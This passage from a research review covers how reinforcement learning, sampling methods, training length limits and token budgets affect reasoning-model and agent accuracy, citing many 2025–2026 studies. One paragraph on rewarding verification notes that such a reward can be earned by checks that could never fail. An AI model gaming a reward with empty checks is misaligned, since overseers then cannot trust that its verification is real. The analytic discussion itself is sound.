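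If checking causes right answers, making a model check more should raise its accuracy. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested this by generating a second response with an added cue to reconsider. Accuracy on mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, as 50,574 answers changed from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong. On crossword clues, accuracy rose by less than half a percentage point. Changes of direction that the models made without a cue did not reliably improve accuracy.

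The mathematics result is much better than Wu's result from adding "Wait", and the models' starting accuracy may explain why. The counts imply that the cue corrected about 23% of the wrong answers and made about 23% of the right ones wrong. Accuracy rose because there were twice as many wrong answers as right ones at the start. At those rates, the same cue would make a model less accurate if it was already right more than half the time, although a stronger model would probably change fewer of its right answers.

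Theory also suggests that the value of reflection depends on whether the model can find its mistakes. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) assumes that a model can sometimes locate an early mistake. In a test with one planted error per trace, Qwen-3-4B-Instruct often identified the exact step containing the error. The traces were short arithmetic chains and equations, where mistakes are easier to spot than in a long proof.

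*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) added checking another way, by rewarding it while training agents to work at a command line. The agents verified more, but their results did not improve further, whereas a penalty for repetition did help. The paper concludes that verification is correlated with success but does not directly cause it.

I think that conclusion is too broad. A reward for verifying can be earned by anything that looks like verification, including checks that could never fail. These agents may also have been checking enough already. Llama started the Countdown experiment with almost none of the behaviour, and introducing it could matter a great deal even if increasing it further does not.

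### Giving the base model many attempts

Perhaps enough compute could make the training unnecessary. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

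Suppose a base model solves one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 2%. Training raises the first to 90% and lowers the second to zero. Average accuracy with one attempt rises from 6% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model is almost certain to solve both, while the trained model still solves only the first.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Trained models were more accurate with one attempt, but their base models overtook them at some point in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' lead. The researchers read the base model's reasoning traces for the hardest GSM8K questions it solved, and found a valid solution for 24 of 25. During one training run,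 single-attempt accuracy rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems while pass@256 fell.

They conclude that the trained model's reasoning was already present in the base model. Their direct evidence is thin, because they compared how probable each model's responses were under the base model on only two problems. The pass@k results are much stronger.

But a high pass@k is useful only if the right answer can be recognised among the attempts. For code, tests can do this. On an ordinary mathematics problem, a base model that is right 2% of the time would produce about five right answers in 256 attempts, and a majority vote would miss them if any wrong answer came up more often. Extra attempts therefore replace training only where checking an answer is easy and reliable.

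Later work disputes whether training must stay within the base model's range. One explanation for the lost problems is that small groups of attempts miss rare successes. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, a group of eight attempts has an 85% chance of containing no right answer, which leaves training nothing to reinforce. Yue and colleagues got slightly better pass@k by raising the group size from 8 to 32, though the base model still scored higher in the end. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a suitable curriculum of training problems can take a model beyond its base model's range.

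The most detailed follow-up mostly supports Yue and colleagues. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 publicly released models with the models they started from, which could already write long traces. When token limits were tight, most of the change came from how often the model finished in time. When the starting model already finished nearly all its attempts, the gain came from the trained model more often solving problems that the starting model could sometimes solve. Problems that only the trained model could solve added at most 2.1 points on any test set. Of 144 physics problems that seemed to be in this group, only 3.5% still seemed to be after more sampling and a closer reading.

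Yang also looked for the step that made a trained model's answer right when its starting model's answer was wrong. In all 26 cases with a clear decisive step, the starting model had written that step in at least one of its attempts. In 17 of those cases, it had written the step in wrong attempts but failed to carry it through.

### Better sampling without training

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to get the benefit of training from a base model without an answer key. A language model assigns a probability $p(x)$ to every possible response $x$. Their method, power sampling, draws responses in proportion to $p(x)^\alpha$, with $\alpha = 4$, so a response that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as likely to be drawn.

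Power sampling differs from lowering the sampling temperature, which sharpens each choice of token separately. Suppose a response can start with word A, which has one possible continuation, or word B, which has two. The response starting with A has a probability of 40%, and the two starting with B have 30% each. At low temperature the model usually picks B because it is more probable as a first word (60%), while power sampling usually picks A because it leads to the single most probable response.

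Nobody can list every response, so the method approximates this by rewriting. The model writes a block of 192 tokens, goes back to a random earlier point and writes a new version from there. The software keeps the new version $x'$ in place of the old one $x$ with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\; \frac{p(x')^{\alpha}\, q(x \mid x')}{p(x)^{\alpha}\, q(x' \mid x)}\right\}$$

where $q(x' \mid x)$ is the chance of proposing $x'$ when the current version is $x$. It repeats this ten times before moving on to the next block. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with one final response:

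| Model and benchmark | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval (coding) | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH-500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
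| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

Power sampling nearly matched GRPO on mathematics for the two Qwen models and beat it on code. However, these GRPO models are weak baselines, because they trained only on mathematics and the Phi model became worse at coding. Lowering the sampling temperature, which needs no extra tokens, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B about two-thirds of GRPO's gain on MATH-500. Removing one standard prompt template also raised the same model's MATH-500 score from 50.6% to 69.0% in tests by Liu and colleagues, so some of the apparent gain from training may be recovery from an unsuitable prompt.

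The gains in accuracy also came with only slightly longer responses. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 600 tokens per response on MATH-500 before training, 671 after GRPO and 679 with power sampling. GRPO raised accuracy by 29 points while making responses only 12% longer. Power sampling used more compute, generating about 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, but nearly all of them were in drafts that don't appear in the final response.

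That cost makes the method hard to apply to long reasoning. With the same settings, the multiplier grows in proportion to the length of the response, so a response ten times as long would need about 88 times the usual number of tokens. Karan and Du show that sampling can replace a modest amount of training on short answers, but they don't show that it can replace the training behind a model that reasons for 20,000 tokens. Later papers such as *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) develop variants of the method.

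### Causes of learning and causes of answers

The best-supported claim is that checking and backtracking help a model learn. Gandhi and colleagues varied these behaviours while keeping the training the same, and the length-matched control rules out extra tokens as the explanation. Kang and colleagues' fine-tuning results support a similar claim in mathematics, with a different kind of training. But the evidence comes from small models and concerns whether a model has the behaviours at all when training starts, so it gives no reason to expect that adding more checking will keep helping.

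Checking and backtracking are less often the cause of a particular right answer. In the models that Kang and colleagues studied, checking after a first answer corrects at most a few percent of answers. Backtracking before the first answer could matter more, but much of it also seems unnecessary. When Yang trained an 8-billion-parameter model on physics problems, words such as "wait" and "actually" became half as common in its reasoning traces, but its accuracy did not change on the problems it finished both before and after training.

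## How the length limit used in training shapes the curve

Yang found that when token limits were tight, reinforcement learning mostly changed how often a model finished within the limit. Developers also limit the length of each attempt during training, mainly because long attempts are expensive. An attempt that reaches this training length limit without an answer earns no reward, even if it was on course to be right. Training can therefore teach a model to fit its reasoning into the limit. Zavidnyi and colleagues at JetBrains Research measured what happens when such a model later gets more tokens.

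### Three models before and after training

The team trained three small models with GRPO on competition mathematics. Qwen3.5-4B could write up to 4,000 or 8,000 tokens per attempt, and Gemma4-E2B and Nemotron-3-Nano-4B up to 1,000 or 2,000. All of these limits were below the length at which the models usually finished an AIME problem. The researchers trained each of the six combinations three times and tested the results on the 60 problems from AIME 2024 and 2025. The largest test budget was 64,000 tokens for Qwen and 16,000 for the other two. The table gives average accuracy in percent:

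| Model and training limit | Before training, at the limit | After training, at the limit | Before training, largest budget | After training, largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 4,000 | 1.1 | 35.9 | 78.3 | 48.2 |
| Qwen, 8,000 | 7.8 | 50.2 | 78.3 | 53.7 |
| Gemma, 1,000 | 0.0 | 10.9 | 41.1 | 16.3 |
| Gemma, 2,000 | 1.1 | 15.9 | 41.1 | 20.6 |
| Nemotron, 1,000 | 3.3 | 26.7 | 59.4 | 34.1 |
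| Nemotron, 2,000 | 23.3 | 35.9 | 59.4 | 46.3 |

In all 18 runs, training raised accuracy at the training limit and lowered it at the largest budget. The trained models rarely used the extra tokens. With a budget of 16,000 tokens, Nemotron averaged about 6,100 before training, 2,000 after training with the 2,000-token limit and 1,000 after training with the 1,000-token limit. Zavidnyi and colleagues call this "budget internalization", because the limit has become part of how the model behaves. Training on 104 types of automatically generated reasoning problems, instead of competition mathematics, produced the same gain and loss on AIME.

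The loss at large budgets was much smaller on other tests than on AIME. With a budget of 64,000 tokens, Qwen trained with the 8,000-token limit scored 2.2 points below the starting model on GPQA Diamond and 1.0 point below it on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. Its answers shrank from 11,150 tokens to 4,560 on GPQA and from 38,320 to 8,310 on LiveCodeBench. Many users would accept losses that small in exchange for shorter answers, though few would accept the loss on AIME. Nemotron trained with the 2,000-token limit gained 4 points on GPQA.

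### Two budget effects and two training effects

Zavidnyi and colleagues tested one of the Qwen models more thoroughly, with 16 attempts per AIME problem. It had trained with the 8,000-token limit. The figures differ slightly from the averages above because they come from a single training run:

| Test budget (tokens) | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.3% | 9.2% | 34.2% | 65.4% | 78.8% |
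| After training | 22.7% | 50.4% | 56.5% | 56.5% | 56.5% |

This is a measured version of the invented table of checkpoints and budgets earlier in the report. Raising the budget from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens adds 69.6 points before training and 6.1 points after it. Training adds 41.2 points at 8,000 tokens and takes away 22.3 at 64,000. The interaction is

$$I = 56.5 - 50.4 - 78.8 + 9.2 = -63.5$$

The trained model with 64,000 tokens scores 47.3 points more than the starting model with 8,000. If we switch to the trained weights first, training adds 41.2 points and the larger budget adds 6.1, or 13% of the gain. If we raise the budget first, it adds 69.6 points, or 147% of the gain, and training then removes 22.3. The shares of the gain due to learned behaviour and to the budget therefore depend on which we change first. The starting model also has the highest score in the table, so anyone who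 can use 64,000 tokens on these problems would do better without this training.

The starting model was already a reasoning model that wrote long traces, and it ran out of tokens in nearly all its attempts at 8,000 tokens. Its 9.2% score at that budget is therefore a poor measure of its ability. At 16,000 tokens it finished about 33% of its attempts and scored 34%, and at 32,000 it finished about 67% and scored 65%. (The finishing rates and scores come from different samples, so they don't match exactly.) Nearly every answer it completed within 32,000 tokens was right, so up to that point its curve mostly measures how many traces fit under the cap. The trained model, by contrast, finished every attempt within 16,000 tokens but got 43.5% of them wrong.

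### Stopping in time and reasoning more briefly

Training might only have taught the model to answer before its tokens ran out. To check this, Zavidnyi and colleagues used budget forcing to make the starting model answer when it reached the limit. If training had taught nothing else, this should close the gap with the trained model. The table gives accuracy in percent at a budget of about 4,000 tokens, using Qwen trained with the 4,000-token limit:

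| Benchmark | Starting model | Starting model, forced to answer | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 0.6 | 9.4 | 35.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4.0 | 60.3 | 67.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 5.3 | 19.8 | 31.1 |

Forcing an answer closed about 90% of the gap on GPQA, just over half on LiveCodeBench and a quarter on AIME. On GPQA, the starting model had often reasoned far enough to answer, or at least to choose well among four options. On AIME it usually hadn't reasoned far enough, so the trained model must have learned to reach more of the answers in fewer tokens.

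The team also tried the reverse, making the trained model continue. They removed its final answer, added "Wait", and repeated this up to four times with a cap of 64,000 tokens. Accuracy didn't change on AIME but rose by 2.7 points on GPQA and 5.0 on LiveCodeBench. Zavidnyi and colleagues conclude that training had compressed the model's reasoning rather than only teaching it to stop early. The evidence that it hadn't only learned to stop early is weaker than it looks, because the forced continuations added only about 2,600 tokens on average and the trained model still wrote far less than the starting model did.

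Telling the model its budget didn't help much either. In a separate run, the prompt stated a budget of 4,000 tokens throughout training. Without that statement, the trained model still averaged only 5,600 tokens and scored 52.2% on AIME, compared with 76.1% for the starting model. But it had trained with only one budget, so it had no chance to learn how to respond to others.

### Why a limit becomes a habit

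Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem under an 8,000-token limit. Two finish with the right answer. The other six run out of tokens, although five of them would have reached the right answer within 15,000. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so GRPO gives each finished attempt an advantage of +1.73 and each unfinished one −0.58. The update makes the text of all six unfinished attempts less probable, including the five that were on course for the right answer.

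To find which part of the procedure matters, Zavidnyi and colleagues changed one thing at a time and retrained Qwen. The last two rows used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. All figures are AIME accuracy in percent:

| Training | At 8,000 tokens | At 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2 | 78.8 |
| Standard GRPO | 50.4 | 56.5 |
| Easier problems (GSM8K) | 20.7 | 72.0 |
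| Harder problems (Nemotron-RL-Math-v2) | 43.3 | 54.6 |
| Unfinished attempts left out of the update | 38.3 | 59.7 |
| Extra penalty for the last 512 tokens before the limit | 44.2 | 50.0 |
| Unfinished attempts forced to answer | 7.0 | 77.2 |
| Dr. GRPO | 48.4 | 55.6 |
| Weak anchoring to the starting model | 47.1 | 56.2 |
| Strong anchoring to the starting model | 32.4 | 70.1 |
| Fine-tuning on naturally short traces | 7.8 | 83.0 |
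| Fine-tuning on artificially cut traces | 18.5 | 40.4 |

Each row is one training run, and most scores have a 95% interval of roughly 10 points either way, so only the large differences are informative. Dr. GRPO's result rules out GRPO's division by token count as the main cause.

Anchoring adds a penalty that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of the starting model. Strong anchoring preserved much of the accuracy at 64,000 tokens but lost nearly half of the gain at 8,000. Training on easier problems had a similar effect. Only 24% of the starting model's attempts at GSM8K ran past 8,000 tokens, compared with 79% for the standard training problems and 99% for the harder set. This fits the idea that unfinished attempts cause the loss of accuracy, although the model already solved 92% of the GSM8K problems and had less to learn from them. Anchoring and easier problems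 may both work simply by making the model change less.

Forcing unfinished attempts to answer during training removed almost all of the loss at 64,000 tokens, and all of the gain at 8,000. When an answer is extracted at the limit, training does little to reward the model for finishing by itself. But the researchers tested this model without forced answers, so an attempt that ran out of tokens scored zero. Its score of 7.0% doesn't show how it would do at 8,000 tokens if answers were also forced at test time, which a developer could easily arrange.

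The two fine-tuning runs show that reinforcement learning isn't necessary for the effect. Both used Qwen's own correct solutions, with no more than about 4,000 tokens of reasoning. In the first set, the reasoning had ended naturally. For the second, the researchers cut longer traces at 4,096 tokens, made the model answer, and kept the cases where the answer was right. The model trained on the first set scored 83.0% at 64,000 tokens, and the model trained on the second scored 40.4%. Training on short examples therefore did no harm unless the reasoning had been cut off. The sets probably also differ in difficulty, because naturally short traces tend to come from easier problems, but harder problems alone wouldn't obviously teach a model to stop early.

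None of the changes kept both the gain at the training limit and the starting model's accuracy at 64,000 tokens.

### Short limits can change the method

The training limit can also affect how a model solves problems when it has enough tokens at test time. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What Seems Necessary*, trained versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve polynomial equations, with limits from 128 to 4,096 tokens. They then tested every version with a 4,096-token limit. On new polynomial equations, accuracy stopped improving once the training limit reached 256 tokens. On mixed arithmetic, which the model hadn't trained on, accuracy kept rising as the training limit grew.

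With limits of 128 or 256 tokens, the reward stayed near zero for a long time, then rose just as the responses suddenly became much shorter. The model had learned to answer with little working, which was good enough for the training problems but transferred less well. A developer who checked only the training task would have seen no reason to use a limit above 256 tokens.

The same problem occurs in larger projects. *Athena-Brain Technical Report* (2026), on a model for controlling robots, compares training limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, using a reward that also favours short answers. The 4,000-token limit substantially lowered performance on complex reasoning. The 16,000-token limit improved performance while making responses only moderately longer, and the developers adopted it.

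### The best length after training

Developers can also shorten reasoning by putting a price on length and keeping the limit high. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, an ICML 2026 paper, compares three small models trained this way at several prices, all with a limit of 16,000 tokens. One of its methods, called ALP, uses the reward

$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] - \beta\,\ell\,\max\!\left(a, \tfrac{1}{G}\right)$$

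Here $\ell$ is the length of the response, $a$ is the share of the model's $G$ attempts at the problem that were correct, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the length penalty. The penalty per token is larger on problems the model solves more often. If $\beta$ is 0.02 per thousand tokens, for example, the penalty for a 5,000-token response is 0.09 on a problem the model solves 90% of the time and 0.01 on one it solves 10% of the time.

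In many of the comparisons, accuracy rose with average length, peaked, and then levelled off or fell. On AIME 2024, the best version of Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per response, while the version with no length penalty used more than 12,000 and scored 19.5%. The pattern also appeared in code generation. It was weaker for Qwen3-1.7B, where the version with no penalty matched or slightly beat the best penalised one.

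The researchers then looked at the most common answer to each problem across many samples. The share of problems where this answer was right kept rising with length, even where the accuracy of single samples had stopped rising or begun to fall. An invented example with two problems shows how both can happen:

| | Right answer, problem 1 | Right answer, problem 2 | Average accuracy | Most common answer right |
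|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained to write less | 90% of samples | 20%, with one wrong answer at 50% | 55% | 1 of 2 |
| Model trained to write more | 60% of samples | 40%, with no wrong answer above 15% | 50% | 2 of 2 |

The second model's typical answer to problem 2 is better, but its samples are more scattered on problem 1. Ghosal and colleagues attributed the harm from forced thinking to scatter around a typical answer that stays the same. In these trained models, the typical answer also improves, so single-sample accuracy falls only when the extra scatter outweighs that improvement.

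The best training length therefore depends on how people will use the model. A version that writes less may suit someone who takes a single answer, while one that writes more may do better when the final answer is chosen by majority vote. The cause of the scatter is less clear. All versions of a model were trained for the same number of steps, and long attempts are harder to learn from, so the versions that write the most may just have been less well trained.

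### Training a model to use more than its limit

In *e3*, Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models on easy mathematics problems with three different length limits. The model trained with a 4,000-token limit did best when tested at 4,000 tokens, but did not improve as the test budget rose from 8,000 to 32,000. When tested at 16,000 tokens, the model trained with a 16,000-token limit did worse than the one trained with 8,000. The researchers attribute this to noisy updates from very long attempts. The 8,000-token limit gave the best results at larger test budgets.

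They aimed for compute extrapolation, where a model keeps improving at test budgets above those it trained with. The existing open models they tested did this poorly, gaining almost nothing on AIME 2025 when the budget rose from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens.

Setlur and colleagues argue that a model can extrapolate past its training length limit if it has learned to search, and that search works when checking an answer is easier than finding one. As with pass@k, the chance that at least one attempt is right grows with the number of attempts, but here the model makes them all within a single trace. If each guess is right 20% of the time and the model always recognises a right answer, ten independent guesses succeed 89% of the time. If it can't recognise a right answer, the extra guesses improve accuracy little.

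The researchers tested this with Llama-3.2-3B, which can check a Countdown solution more reliably than it can find one but is poor at checking long multiplication. After training on Countdown with limits of 512 to 1,024 tokens, the model kept improving at 8 to 16 times those budgets. After training on multiplication, it gained at most 2 points from 16 times as many tokens. When they first fine-tuned it on multiplication traces that included checks, it kept improving beyond the training limit there too. This is further evidence that learned behaviour matters, both for accuracy at a given budget and for how much accuracy rises with more tokens.

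Their account of how reinforcement learning lengthens traces also helps explain the JetBrains result. When a wrong attempt finishes within the limit, the update makes every token in it less probable, including the marker that ends the response, so the model becomes more likely to continue, perhaps with a check. An attempt that hits the limit has no end marker, so the update only makes its long text less probable. The same kind of penalty can therefore lengthen reasoning when most wrong attempts finish and shorten it when most of them hit the limit.

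The *e3* recipe raises the difficulty and the limit together. The model, Qwen3-1.7B, first trained on easy problems with 8,000 tokens and then on medium and hard ones with 16,000. To choose a limit $B$ at each stage, the researchers suggest the smallest reasonable one that satisfies

$$J(2B) \le 1.2\,J(B)$$

where $J(B)$ is the current model's accuracy on the next set of problems with budget $B$. In other words, doubling the limit should improve accuracy by no more than a fifth. The finished model scored 43.8% on AIME 2025, up from 35.5%, and kept improving up to 32,000 tokens, twice its training limit. It also gained more from the extra budget than it did from repeated use of "Wait".

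By this rule, the limits in the JetBrains study were much too low. Before training, Qwen3.5-4B's AIME accuracy rose from 9.2% to 34.2% when the budget doubled from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens. If AIME is a fair guide to the training problems, the rule would require a limit of at least 32,000 tokens. The two studies are compatible, because the JetBrains study shows what happens when most attempts hit the limit, which the other study's rule is meant to avoid.

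### Working in rounds

Several of the same researchers later concluded that such curricula stop helping at about three to four times the training limit. *Reasoning Cache* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) avoids very long traces. The model reasons for up to 16,000 tokens, writes a summary of one or two paragraphs, discards the trace, and starts again from the problem and the summary. It can repeat this many times without writing a trace longer than those it trained on. During training, the model learns to improve on its own summaries.

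On the November 2025 problems from HMMT, a mathematics tournament, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way scored 40% with 16,000 tokens and nearly 70% with 512,000. At 192,000 tokens, the untrained model scored 39.8% with one ordinary trace and 56.7% with the summaries, while the trained model scored 66.3% with the summaries. The summaries added about 17 points without changing the weights, and training added about 10 more.

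Repeated sampling doesn't obviously explain this. The researchers collected problems that the untrained model had failed in all 256 separate attempts, then gave both models 16 attempts at each problem, with 256,000 tokens per attempt. The untrained model solved 20% of the problems at least once, and the trained model solved nearly 35%. The 16 attempts at each problem add up to about 256 rounds of 16,000 tokens, which matches the original number of separate attempts. The rounds therefore seem to have built on each other, though another 256 separate attempts might also have solved a few of these problems.

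The procedure as a whole extrapolates, but this doesn't show that a single trace can grow to 512,000 tokens and remain useful. Metel and colleagues found something similar when they forced a model to continue while hiding most of the earlier text from it.

Other recent work changes the reward. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) rewards longer reasoning during training, on the view that models need it to explore. *Timely Machine* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the model a time limit that varies by task. A late answer earns nothing, and a correct answer on time earns a bonus that grows with the share of the time used. Under a tight limit on AIME, the paper's 8-billion-parameter model finished 53% of problems on time, compared with 30% for Qwen3-8B. Its accuracy was 33%, compared with 27% for Qwen3-8B, a difference of two problems out of 30. The model had also trained on a large set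 of timed examples.

### Small models and frontier training

Zavidnyi and colleagues trained models with 4 to 5 billion active parameters, and *e3* used smaller ones. Nearly all of this training was on mathematics. The JetBrains team repeated only its main AIME experiment with several random seeds and tested only GRPO and close variants.

Frontier training may differ from the JetBrains study in ways that affect the curve. DeepSeek let R1-Zero write at least four times as many tokens per attempt as any model in that study. Many developers now train one model at several effort levels, which Zavidnyi and colleagues suggest might prevent budget internalization, though they didn't test this. Reflection's Beam model gained from a wider range of effort as training went on, the opposite of what happened to Qwen.

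Raising the limit doesn't remove the problem, because tasks get longer too. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) reports a linear relationship between accuracy and the logarithm of reasoning tokens over a training run on competitive programming that counted overlong answers as wrong. The cost of training on ever longer attempts then led the model's developers to add parallel compute. A 100,000-token limit might affect a model's work on week-long tasks the way an 8,000-token limit affected Qwen's work on AIME, if a similar share of training attempts reached the limit.

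## Agents given very large token budgets

Because agents work in rounds, they can use far more tokens than fit in one reasoning trace. Until recently, very large budgets did little to improve results. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that in tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, most models stopped improving far below their token limits. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that a much larger budget gave one model a negligible gain on Cybench, a set of security tasks.

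The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a different pattern in models released in November 2025. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) gave agents up to 50 million tokens per attempt at private security tasks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let the agents solve about another 8% of the tasks. The success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled, and newer models gained more than older ones. The average run at the full limit cost about $10.

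### Gains on seven benchmarks

McFadyen and colleagues extended this kind of test to other kinds of work. Their main experiment covered three generations of two model families, Claude Opus (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and GPT-5 (5, 5.2 and 5.4). Each model made ten attempts at every task, five of them with feedback on its answers. They added data that AISI had already collected on two security benchmarks, for a total of 12 models. One benchmark has 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent exploits a weakness in a small system to retrieve a hidden string. The other, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network.

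In the table, the gain is the average rise in score, in percentage points, from the largest budget that other evaluators typically use to the largest one in this study:

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget here | Gain | Models still improving at the largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | All six |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | Mixed |
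| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | Mostly the newer ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | One without feedback, two with it |
| HealthBench Hard (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | None |
| Capture-the-flag tasks | – | 50 million | – | All ten |
| The Last Ones | – | 100 million | – | Three of five |

The two software benchmarks gained little because their typical budgets were already large. Performance on them rose by about 25% as the budget grew from 1 million to 10 million tokens, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026). FrontierMath's gain is uncertain because the study used only 12 problems and the models differed widely.

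"Still improving" is also a weak criterion. McFadyen and colleagues counted a model as improving if its slope over the last doubling of the budget was at least 1 point per tenfold increase. The last doubling therefore had to add only 0.3 points, which on TerminalBench is two more successes in 430 runs.

### Search with a checker

The study's curves can only rise with the budget. If $s_i$ is the best score that run $i$ ever achieves, and $\kappa_i$ is the number of tokens it had used when it first achieved that score, then the average score at budget $t$ is

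$$S(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\,\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t)$$

where $N$ is the number of runs. A run that finds the right answer after 3 million tokens counts as a success at every budget from 3 million upwards, even if the agent later replaces that answer with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. The fall was largest on HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then gave worse ones, and there was none on SWE-Bench Pro.

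The scoring rule therefore already acts as a checker, because it picks out the best of an agent's answers. Feedback gives the agent the same information while it's still working. The table shows how much the score rose from an agent's first answer to its best one, and how many runs used up their budget:

| Benchmark | Gain without feedback (points) | Gain with feedback (points) | Budget used up, without feedback | Budget used up, with feedback |
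|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | 1.9% | 4.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 7.9% | 0.3% |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 | 34.5% | 13.2% |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 5.8% | 5.0% |
| HealthBench Hard | 12.7 | 15.7 | 0.0% | 0.5% |

Suppose an agent can think of five plausible answers to a question, one of which is right, but doesn't know which. If it submits two of them and then starts repeating itself, the chance that it has submitted the right one is 40%. If an evaluator marks each submission right or wrong, the agent can rule out the wrong answers and try the rest, so it is certain to succeed by the fifth submission. The extra tokens help because the evaluator's feedback lets the agent know when to keep looking. Setlur and colleagues found that small models made good use of extra tokens when they could check answers more easily than find them, though in this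 example the evaluator checks the answers instead of the model.

Feedback significantly raised the chance of eventual success only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. On TerminalBench and FrontierMath, agents can already run code to test their work, which may be why feedback on the result added less. The large gain on Humanity's Last Exam is the least likely to carry over to ordinary use, because someone who asks an expert question usually has no answer key. For software, a set of tests can provide this feedback.

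Most runs ended long before their tokens ran out. To save compute, McFadyen and colleagues stopped a run when a language model judged that three or more consecutive submissions gave the same answer. When agents received no feedback, this rule ended 98.1% of the runs on Humanity's Last Exam and 92.1% on SWE-Bench Pro. A flat curve on these benchmarks therefore shows that agents ran out of new answers, and is weak evidence of what another 10 million tokens of new work would achieve.

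Splitting the budget among separate attempts sometimes worked better than spending it all on one. With one attempt at the full budget, models solved 41.7% of the tasks on Humanity's Last Exam. With ten attempts at a tenth of the budget each, at least one was right on 60.6%. Splitting the budget added only 3 points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. Newer models gained less from splitting, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath. These comparisons assume that someone can recognise the right attempt.

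### What newer models do with a larger budget

For each model, the sweep measures how the token budget affects the performance of the whole agent system. If the effect is larger in newer models, then the effect of budget depends on training.

McFadyen and colleagues split the progress between generations into three parts:

- reach, the share of tasks a model solves in at least two runs
- reliability, how often it solves the tasks within its reach
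- efficiency, how many output tokens those solutions take

By their estimates, reach rose between the oldest model and the newest by about 49 points on the capture-the-flag tasks, 25 on TerminalBench and 4 on SWE-Bench Pro. Reliability rose by 22, 15 and 10 points, respectively. The newest model needed about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest on the capture-the-flag tasks, but efficiency didn't improve significantly on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

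They also measured how fast each curve climbs once a model starts solving tasks. The climb was clearly steeper for newer models on the capture-the-flag tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench. On the other three benchmarks where they measured it, steepness had little or no relationship with release date. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (August 2026), from MIRI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, found no consistent trend in the gain per token, but found that newer models keep improving up to larger budgets. This is also an interaction, because tokens beyond the point where an old model stops improving help only the newer model.

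AISI reports that, despite these averages, newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. Some of these reversals may be due to chance, as with the tasks that models lost at higher effort settings. AISI has not yet published the detailed analysis, so it isn't clear how many are real.

### Longer tasks need more tokens

Part of the reason agents keep improving at very large budgets is that some tasks involve a lot of work. For 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own security tasks, AISI took the cheapest successful run by any model and compared its tokens with the time a skilled person would need. The relationship was roughly a power law:

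$$\text{tokens needed} \propto (\text{human time})^{a}, \qquad a \approx 0.7 \text{ to } 1.0$$

With an exponent of 1, a task twice as long needs twice as many tokens, and with 0.7 it needs about 1.6 times as many. AISI's rough examples are thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task, a faster increase than the fitted exponent implies. Individual tasks vary a lot around the trend. The Last Ones, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours, took models at least 30 million tokens to complete.

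The fit has a selection problem because it can include only tasks that some agent solved. It leaves out long tasks that needed more tokens than the cap allowed, so the true exponent may be higher. The fit could also overestimate the exponent, because short tasks have more successful runs, and the fewest tokens used in any run tends to be lower when there are more runs.

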